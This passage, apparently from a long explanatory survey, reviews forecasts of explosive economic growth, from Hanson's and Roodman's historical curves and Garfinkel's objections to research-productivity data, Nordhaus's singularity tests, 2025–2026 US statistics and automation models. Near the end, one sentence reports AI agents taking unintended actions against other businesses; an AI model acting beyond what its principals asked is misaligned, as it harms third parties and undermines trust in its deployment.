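Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Hanson calculated that another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow 67-million-fold in a year. He called such suggestions fantastic, but added that a forecast of farming or industry would once have sounded just as fantastic.

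His later essay *The Great Cycle Rule* uses rounder doubling times of 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years. The jumps are then about 250-fold and 67-fold, and a third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the estimate for industry, although every version predicts growth far faster than any yet seen.

Timing is harder to forecast. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition about forty years too late. Depending on what he held constant between transitions, his preferred version put the next one in 1976, 1996, 2067 or 2075. Two of those dates had already passed when he revised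 the paper in May 2000.

In the model's preferred version, the growth rate at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the old and new rates. For a transition centered on 2020, that average is about 5.5% a year, and growth would keep rising afterward. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, so the industrial speed-up that the model predicted has not arrived. This doesn't rule out a further jump, but it weakens the case for calculating one from a 6.3-year doubling time.

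Hanson's argument also relies on very few transitions. His data contain two, and he gets a third by adding the growth of animal brains before humans, which he admits is not directly comparable to economic output. Two or three cases can show that large jumps are possible, but they provide little evidence about how often jumps happen or how large they usually are.

### Roodman adds chance

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, went back to a single accelerating process and gave chance a place in it. Informally, his model is

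growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, s is a constant, and δ covers gains and losses that don't depend on the size of the economy. B measures how strongly growth responds to size. It is zero for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's equation for population. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises that part of the growth rate by nearly half.

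The shocks matter because their effects last. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early run of good luck can bring the take-off forward by thousands of years. In the Open Philanthropy account, Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that all start with the world economy of 10,000 BC. Output explodes before 3000 BC in one of them and has not exploded by AD 5000 in several others. The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations.

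He hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain. But when he started the simulations from output in 2019, half of them reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is vastly greater.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to data up to each date and comparing its predictions with the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so he concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

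The second problem has grown since then. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, roughly three times the actual rate. Roodman put the paper on a preprint server in May 2026, but the text is still from June 2020 and its data end in 2019.

He never expected infinite output. In one simulation he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could shoot up, perhaps because of AI, or fall sharply. This claim is much weaker than a forecast for 2047, and the evidence supports it better.

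### Garfinkel's objections

All these curves depend on figures for periods when hardly anyone recorded population or output. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher interested in the long-run effects of AI, examined the figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which he described as a hobby project. He found very little evidence that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century.

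According to Garfinkel, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson (2000) discarded the figures for still earlier times because the ecologist Edward Deevey, who published them in 1960, cited no sources. A curve that fits such numbers may only reflect the assumptions of the people who made them up. Kremer considered this danger, but thought the historians he relied on assumed that population rose in steps and then levelled off, an assumption that would have worked against his result.

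The early figures in his own table give little support for a steady acceleration. The table puts the population at 7 million around 4000 BC, growing by 0.069% a year, and at 170 million in the year 1, growing by 0.056%. The population was 24 times as large by then, so if the growth rate were proportional to population, it should also have been 24 times as high.

Averages over longer periods fit Kremer's argument better. Population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600. But this doubling depends on the population figure for the year 1. Kremer uses 170 million, and his appendix includes another historian's estimate of 300 million. With that estimate and no other changes, growth is 0.043% a year before the year 1 and 0.037% after it, so the acceleration disappears.

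Nobody disputes that growth rose around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel argued that a single transition, spread over a few centuries, explains this rise at least as well as hyperbolic growth that began with the first farmers. The archaeological data he trusted most were slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He also suspected that inventors contributed less to growth before modern times than Kremer's model implies. He concluded mainly that we know very little about early growth, and he saw less reason than others did to expect another explosion.

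### Was it one curve or several jumps?

Paul Christiano, who had earlier defended faster-than-exponential growth against Felten, replied in a comment under Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence, because growth was evidently even slower before farming and has clearly accelerated since 1500. He also objected that a model with three separate exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Finally, he pointed out that the belief in distinct agricultural and industrial revolutions comes from the same sort of informal history that Garfinkel distrusts.

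The better data, from 1500 onward, show a gradual rise in population growth. In Kremer's table, it goes from 0.23% a year after 1650 to 0.58% after 1800, 0.83% after 1900 and 2% in the 1960s. These figures are good evidence that growth accelerated for several centuries. But a slow industrial transition would produce much the same pattern, so they are poor evidence about whether growth had been accelerating for ten thousand years.

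Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly argued against a growth rate exactly proportional to size, which means a B of 1. Growth also accelerates if B is between zero and 1, so rejecting Kremer's version does not rule out acceleration in general. Roodman agreed that growth may have come in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

Even so, a history of separate jumps doesn't necessarily imply a calmer future. Hanson used such a history to forecast an economy that doubles in weeks. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, similarly argues that if industry was a new mode of growth, there could be another. The disagreement matters more for how one forecasts, because forecasters can extend a single curve to a date but have to say what would cause another jump.

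### Could AI repair the loop?

AI is the usual candidate for restarting Kremer's loop, which stopped when richer societies no longer turned extra output into extra people, and therefore into extra inventors. If AI systems could do inventors' work, a richer society could build and run more computers. More output would again fund more research, and the resulting ideas would raise output further, without larger families. People can also build machines far faster than they can raise and educate children, so the new loop could run faster than the old one.

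Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes a broader version of this argument, in which machines replace human labour throughout the economy. Davidson found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very well for workers. He also argued that even people who trust none of the models should allow some chance that growth will again increase greatly, because it has done so over history for reasons that nobody fully understands.

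The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that such results are fragile, because growth eventually settles down instead of exploding if each addition to the stock of machines brings even slightly less benefit than the one before. Population history cannot settle this, because no recorded society could manufacture inventors. It can show only that growth probably accelerated when the supply of inventors grew along with output, and that population growth slowed once that connection broke. Whether computers can restore the connection depends on how much of an inventor's work they can do, and on how much harder new ideas become to find.

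## Research effort, productivity statistics and the economy today

Economists can estimate how hard new ideas are to find by comparing research effort with the progress that follows. The best-known comparison shows that maintaining the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers. American productivity also grew more slowly after 1970 than in the previous fifty years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology as a whole was accelerating. Productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but only to about its postwar average.

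### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the percentage growth that each researcher produces. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever, as many economic models assume. To count researchers, the economists divided research spending by the average pay of male college graduates, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. Less able researchers count for less on this measure because they earn less.

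Moore's law is their clearest example. In a working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat the growth in transistors per chip as a steady 35% a year since 1971, or a doubling every two years. They added up research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. By 2014 the industry's research effort had grown 18-fold while chips kept improving at the same rate, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Counting research spending in other ways gives industry-wide declines between 8-fold and 26-fold.

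They repeated the analysis for crops, medicine and the whole US economy. For medicine, they measured research by the number of published clinical trials. For the economy, they measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

| Field | Period | Measure of progress | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
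| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number of US approvals | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 25-fold |
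| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 41-fold |

Research productivity has sometimes risen instead of falling. For cotton, it rose by 1.3% a year if crop protection is included. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less productive, and the productivity of drug research partly recovered after 2007. Among listed companies, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, but it rose at between 12% and 22% of them, depending on how many decades the sample covers.

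Kurzweil could accept the declines in single fields, since he expects new methods to replace exhausted ones. The figure for the whole economy is a better test of his view because it includes any new fields that inventors opened up. Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, which brought no increase in growth. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace.

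### How quickly research gets harder

Bloom and colleagues suggest a formula for this decline:

growth rate of A = α·A^(−β)·S

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. The estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology improves. This is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, for chips and about 3.4 for the whole economy.

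If the number of researchers stopped growing, a β of 0.2 implies that the growth rate of chip density would halve once chips held 32 times as many transistors. With a β of 3.4, the growth rate of the economy's technology would halve after an improvement of only 23%, which would take about twenty years. Chip research therefore gets harder unusually slowly, but its productivity fell fast because the industry expanded its research so much.

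With a fixed research workforce, the exponent φ in Sandberg's equation for runaway growth is 1 − β. If β is positive, φ is below 1 and percentage growth fades. Technology can then accelerate only if research effort grows faster and faster, which is why so many forecasts depend on machines that do research.

### Are ideas harder to find, or worth less?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog note, objects to the comparison. By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level. The note argues that it is unsurprising for the latest doubling to take 25 times as many researchers, because going from 32 million to 64 million is a far larger step than going from one to two. Measured in transistors, each researcher now achieves far more than before.

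This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But forecasts of acceleration are about percentage growth, so the paper's measure is the relevant one.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question whether ideas are getting harder to find. They tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms get more patents per unit of research spending than they used to. Firms whose patents grow faster still tend to raise their productivity faster, and that relationship has been fairly steady. But the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

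If patents are a reasonable measure of new ideas, research has not become less productive, and something else is holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. But patents are an imperfect measure, because a company can file two patents on work it would once have covered with one.

If good ideas are scarce, AI that finds them would remove the main obstacle to growth, but it would add less if the trouble is in bringing ideas to market. On either account, the country spends far more on research than it did in the 1960s without growing faster.

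### Gordon's slowdown

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the great acceleration is already over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculates that US output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and about 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. He attributes the earlier growth to inventions that could each transform life only once, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water. He thinks progress after 1970 was rapid mainly in entertainment, communication and computing.

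Productivity growth sped up between 1996 and 2004, as companies put computers and the internet to use. Gordon regarded this as temporary. According to Bloom and colleagues, he expected growth to return, at best, to the slower rates of 1973 to 1996.

Official figures leave out much of the value of free online services, so they may understate recent progress. Gordon replies that earlier figures also left out much of the value of clean water and electric light. His account of past growth is a problem for Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, since five doublings after 1970 should have shown up in output per hour. Gordon's forecast has been less accurate than his account of the past so far, because productivity has grown faster since 2019 than the roughly 1.5% a year it averaged from 1973 to 1996.

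### The dispute over disruptive papers and patents

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in the research record itself. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, which Nature published in 2023, they examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. Their measure, the CD index, is

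CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, for work that consolidates what people already knew, to 1, for work that displaces it. They counted citations over the five years after publication. The average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, although the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same.

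Missing data can produce such a fall. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot count later citations to those references, so b and c are zero and the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. If 20% of early entries lacked references, only 2% of later ones did, and all other papers averaged 0.05 throughout, the overall average would drop from 0.24 to about 0.07 even though science had not changed.

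Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that this had happened in the original data. Entries with no recorded references became less common over time, but most of the documents behind them did contain references. A plotting mistake had left these entries out of the published charts, though they remained in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

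A reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), defends the original result, reporting a substantial decline even with the critics' own dataset, index and exclusions. It also objects that the critics' sample includes children's books, and it counts nearly 100 other studies that document declining disruptiveness. Some decline may well be real, but the missing references inflated the original figures so much that they don't reliably show how large it is.

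Even a sound estimate would be a poor measure of the speed of progress. Engineers who refine a known way of making chips would count as consolidators even while chip density doubled every two years. Longer reference lists also tend to push the index towards zero, because they give later authors a larger set of earlier works to cite.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what national statistics would look like if such a singularity were on its way. In his model, computers and software keep getting cheaper. If firms can easily use them in place of workers, they buy so much more that information technology, the fastest-improving part of the economy, comes to dominate it, and overall growth accelerates. If firms cannot easily replace workers, spending on computers shrinks as a share of the total, and the slowly improving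 parts of the economy hold growth back.

The model implies several changes that economists could see before growth became extreme.

| What to measure | If a singularity were approaching | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It keeps rising | Failed |
| Capital's share of national income | It rises towards 100% | Passed, slowly |
| Price of investment goods relative to wages | It falls faster and faster | Failed |
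| Capital stock relative to output | It rises rapidly | Failed |
| Computers and software as a share of capital | It rises towards 100% | Passed |
| Wage growth | It keeps rising | Failed |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published newer figures on productivity, income shares and pay.

Productivity growth is higher than when he wrote. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), in The Tribune, cites the agency's figures showing that output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But the average since 1947 is about 2.1%, so this is a return to normal. The test also requires growth to keep rising, and it has not. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, gives revised BLS figures of 3.2%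 for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1%.

On the income-share test, the economy has moved further in the direction of a singularity. The Tribune reports that workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Still, if it fell by ten percentage points every 25 years, it would take about 130 years to reach zero. Automation is not the only possible cause of the decline, since weaker unions or less competition between companies could also lower labour's share.

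Pay still fails the test, since real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the same year. In Nordhaus's model, wages accelerate too, because the remaining workers have ever more capital to work with, although slow pay growth may not surprise anyone who expects machines to replace workers cheaply.

### American growth in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the most recent quarter, July to September 2026, which looks much stronger than the annual figures. Such rates show how much productivity would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year, and they vary widely from quarter to quarter. In the third quarter of 2025 the rate was 4.9%, but Productivity Lab's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* puts growth over the year to that quarter at only 1.9%.

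Total output shows a similar pattern. The US economy grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to the Russian financial news site MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), which also reports a Federal Reserve forecast of 2.3% for 2026. The annual rate was 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to official data reported in Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). It jumped to 4.3% in the third quarter.

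The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles these accounts, had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the revision to new estimates of software prices. If software was cheaper than statisticians had assumed, the same spending bought more of it, so measured output rises. The agency made a similar change to its second-quarter figure, which was initially 1.5%.

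AI has clearly contributed to recent growth, though partly through companies' spending on it. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes an economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics who credited a "rampant AI boom" and expected growth to depend increasingly on investment. Building a data centre raises measured output, whether or not its computers later make anyone more productive. Railway construction also added to output, even on lines that never made a profit.

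### More activity than output

Most US firms still do not use AI. The share that report using it rose rapidly, from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both discussed in August 2026. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee occasionally drafts a letter with AI.

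Programmers took up AI early, so their work gives a better idea of what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

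Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it, and writing code faster does not speed up those steps by the same amount. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing products in ways that a count of releases misses. Trials that time individual developers leave out most of this process, so their results can't simply be scaled up to a company or an industry.

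In August 2026 the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports their evidence. The number of companies set up through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50% in a year, the largest increase the company had seen. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business from 2025 had earned at the same stage.

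These are Stripe's own figures, and they mostly measure activity rather than output. A new company may never sell anything, and Stripe can gain customers by taking them from its competitors. The revenue figure comes closer to output, but one firm's sales may replace another's. Kahn also cites an analysis of Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that the formation of one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed about flat. That supports Stripe's claim that more people are starting businesses alone. But a new business doesn't necessarily increase national output, since a designer, for example, may leave an agency and do the same work independently.

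### When missing acceleration would count

A technology can be very useful and still barely affect national accounts for years. Suppose AI triples what people produce per hour in tasks that make up 2% of the economy's costs. Those tasks then cost a third as much, which lowers total costs by 1.3%. Spread over five years, the gain adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The BEA revised a single quarter of 2026 by three times as much.

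Firms also need time to reorganise. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth sped up about a decade later. Measured productivity can even fall while firms reorganise, because statisticians count the hours employees spend on reorganising but not most of the value of what they are building.

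An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could be harder still to see in advance. It would begin with machines improving machines inside a few laboratories, which employ a tiny part of the workforce, so national growth could look ordinary until shortly before it changed. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepts Nordhaus's results as evidence against an early singularity and puts the chance of one by 2100 at somewhat under half, but still sees a meaningful chance that it comes soon. That view is reasonable because Nordhaus's tests are better evidence about gradual automation across the economy than about a sudden change that starts in one industry.

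There should be a limit, though, to how long we wait for gains to appear in the productivity statistics, because otherwise no result could count against the forecast. If AI doubled output per hour in tasks that make up 40% of costs, total costs would fall by a fifth and productivity would rise by a quarter. Spread over ten years, that would lift annual productivity growth from about 2% to more than 4%, which is still far below explosive growth. If firms had used AI that widely for a decade and growth were still 2%, the most likely explanation would be that AI saved much less work than its users believed, or that people spent the saved time on things of little value.

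Evidence from single industries can show whether AI is accelerating growth sooner than national statistics can. Programmers already use AI heavily, so if software releases and downloads stay nearly flat for several more years, that would be stronger evidence against acceleration than anything in the national accounts of 2026.

Some forecasts, such as Roodman's curve, predict rapid growth now. They can't be defended on the grounds that adoption takes decades, and today's ordinary growth is already strong evidence against them.

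## Economic models of growth under automation

Research keeps getting harder, yet some economists think growth could accelerate sharply once machines do the research. Others use nearly the same equations and expect little change for decades. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the work machines will eventually do, and how much the work still left to people will limit growth.

### Growth with human researchers

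Most of these models extend the formula that Bloom and colleagues used to describe falling research productivity:

growth rate of A = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is again the level of technology, S the number of researchers, and β how quickly research gets harder. The new exponent, λ, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, because many of the researchers pursue the same discoveries.

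Growth stays constant when the rise in S^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put λ/β at about 0.32 for the US economy, using Bloom and colleagues' estimates. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology then grows by about 1.3%. A country can keep this up for a while by moving people into research, but in the long run the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. With population growth of 1% a year, technology would improve by only about 0.3% a year.

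### When machines do the research

Now suppose that machines, which an economy can build out of its own output, do all the work in factories and laboratories alike. Output is then

Y = A·K^d

where K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI, and d measures how much output rises when there are more of them. If d is 1, doubling the machines doubles output even without better technology. If land or energy is scarce, d is lower.

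Research spending is a share of output, so it grows as output grows. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth becomes hyperbolic if

λ/β + d > 1

If output rises by 10% and the economy keeps investing the same share, it will eventually have 10% more machines and, with λ/β at 0.32, technology that is about 3.2% better. With d at 1, this raises output by about 13.2%, which leads to a further rise of about 17%, and so on. With d at 0.5, the first 10% would lead to a rise of only 8.2%, then 6.7%, and so on toward zero. Each rise is larger than the last only if d is above 0.68.

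Erdil and Besiroglu think d is probably well above that. One argument for a value near 1 is that a company can double its output by copying a factory and its AI workers. The argument fails if the second factory needs something nobody can copy, such as land.

They also argue that explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, might not require any improvement in technology. If the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could add workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of estimates, each worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They also leave out the cost of robots and assume that programmers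 can make software as efficient as the brain. But they hold hardware prices constant, although these have been falling for decades.

### Weak links

If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks can hold back the whole economy. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, and a large supply of one is of little use without the others.

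Take two equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5. Output is

Y = 1/(0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes x₁ unlimited, the first term in the bracket disappears and output is 2. Unlimited productivity in half of the economy's tasks has only doubled total output.

Output rises further if the people who used to do the first task can move to the second.

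| Productivity in the automated task | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes their conclusion that bottlenecks may limit growth, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, because spending shifts towards the work that improves slowly, as in Nordhaus's model. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

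Research has bottlenecks too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Charles Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links, and argues that machines must take over the vast majority of them before growth accelerates. Weak links may also make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because an attacker who uses AI to break one essential part of the financial system can do great damage even if AI is useless at most other things.

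Jones and Tonetti used seventy years of American data to estimate how strong this brake is. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950 but kept buying better machines for the tasks already automated, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. This fits the table, where improving the same machine soon stops helping much.

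Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, their formula gives infinite income around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and its data on which tasks firms automated in which year come from queries to ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

### The last tasks to automate

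Weak links slow growth while people still do many tasks, but make it very fast when only a few are left. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, if machines supply unlimited amounts of every automated task and people move into the remaining fraction f, output is 1/f² times its original level. It is 4 times as high when half the tasks remain and 100 times as high when a tenth remain.

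Suppose, then, that firms automate 1% of the original tasks every year.

| Tasks already automated | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 56% |

Annual growth stays below 5% for more than fifty years and passes 30% only after about ninety. An observer in the thirtieth year would see nothing unusual, even though automation was proceeding on schedule. Slow growth today is therefore compatible with an explosion later, but only if firms eventually automate almost everything. If people permanently kept a tenth of the tasks, output would rise 100-fold and then stop growing. That rise would mean explosive growth of about 36% a year if it took 15 years, but less than 5% a year if it took a century.

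The assumption that AI labor is unlimited is also generous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. If AI never added more than nine times the existing effort to each task, full automation would raise output at most tenfold.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which a singularity can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides agree about how weak links work but disagree about how soon, if ever, automation will eliminate the last of them.

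### Nine objections and even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed three arguments for explosive growth: the research loop, the rapid growth of a digital workforce, and the large one-off gain from automating many tasks in a short time. They also reviewed nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent such growth.

| Objection | Their main answer | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
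|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The incentives to use it are enormous, and England's old bans on exporting machinery failed | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | Unlikely |
| Automation will take many decades | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI won't reliably do what people want | About a quarter of all tasks might have to stay human for this to matter | Unlikely |
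| Official statistics will miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| Research will become even harder | The number of AI workers could still grow quickly | Very unlikely |
| People prefer things made by people | This probably covers only 5% to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
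| Physics limits growth | The limits are too distant to matter this century | Very unlikely |

They concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not. In their introduction, they give those odds for widespread automation and explosive growth both happening, but in their discussion they make the weaker claim that the odds are even if near-complete automation happens first. If automation had an 80% chance, for example, even odds afterwards would make explosive growth 40% likely overall.

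This is a judgement made in 2023, not the result of a formula. Nine objections can matter a great deal together even if each is unlikely to succeed. If each had an independent 8% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that none did would be only 47%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections aren't independent, because very capable AI would help people get around several bottlenecks at once.

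The objection about reliability looks stronger now than in 2023. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that companies may adopt AI more slowly after agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unintended actions against other businesses.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of roughly 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

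The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the two inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times his estimate. Acemoglu's method also counts only savings on work people already do and leaves out any speed-up in research. His estimate is therefore evidence about the next decade of ordinary business use and has little bearing on whether growth could eventually explode.

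### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Anton Korinek (a co-author of the Davidson model), Charles Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a framework that can produce both small and large estimates, depending on its settings. It divides American workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. In the framework, AI can affect the tasks in these occupations but does not directly affect the others, such as construction.

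Each job consists of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is again 0.5. AI either helps a worker with a task or does it alone. When AI does a task alone, the income from that task goes to the owners of machines and software. Displaced workers have to look for new jobs, often in the other group, and many are unemployed while they search.

The scenarios differ mainly in these assumptions:

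| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of their tasks (30% times 40%). The savings on those tasks raise productivity by about 3%. Investors respond by building more machines and computers, so the capital stock is 13.8% larger than otherwise, and GDP is 8.3% higher.

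| Result in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
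| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
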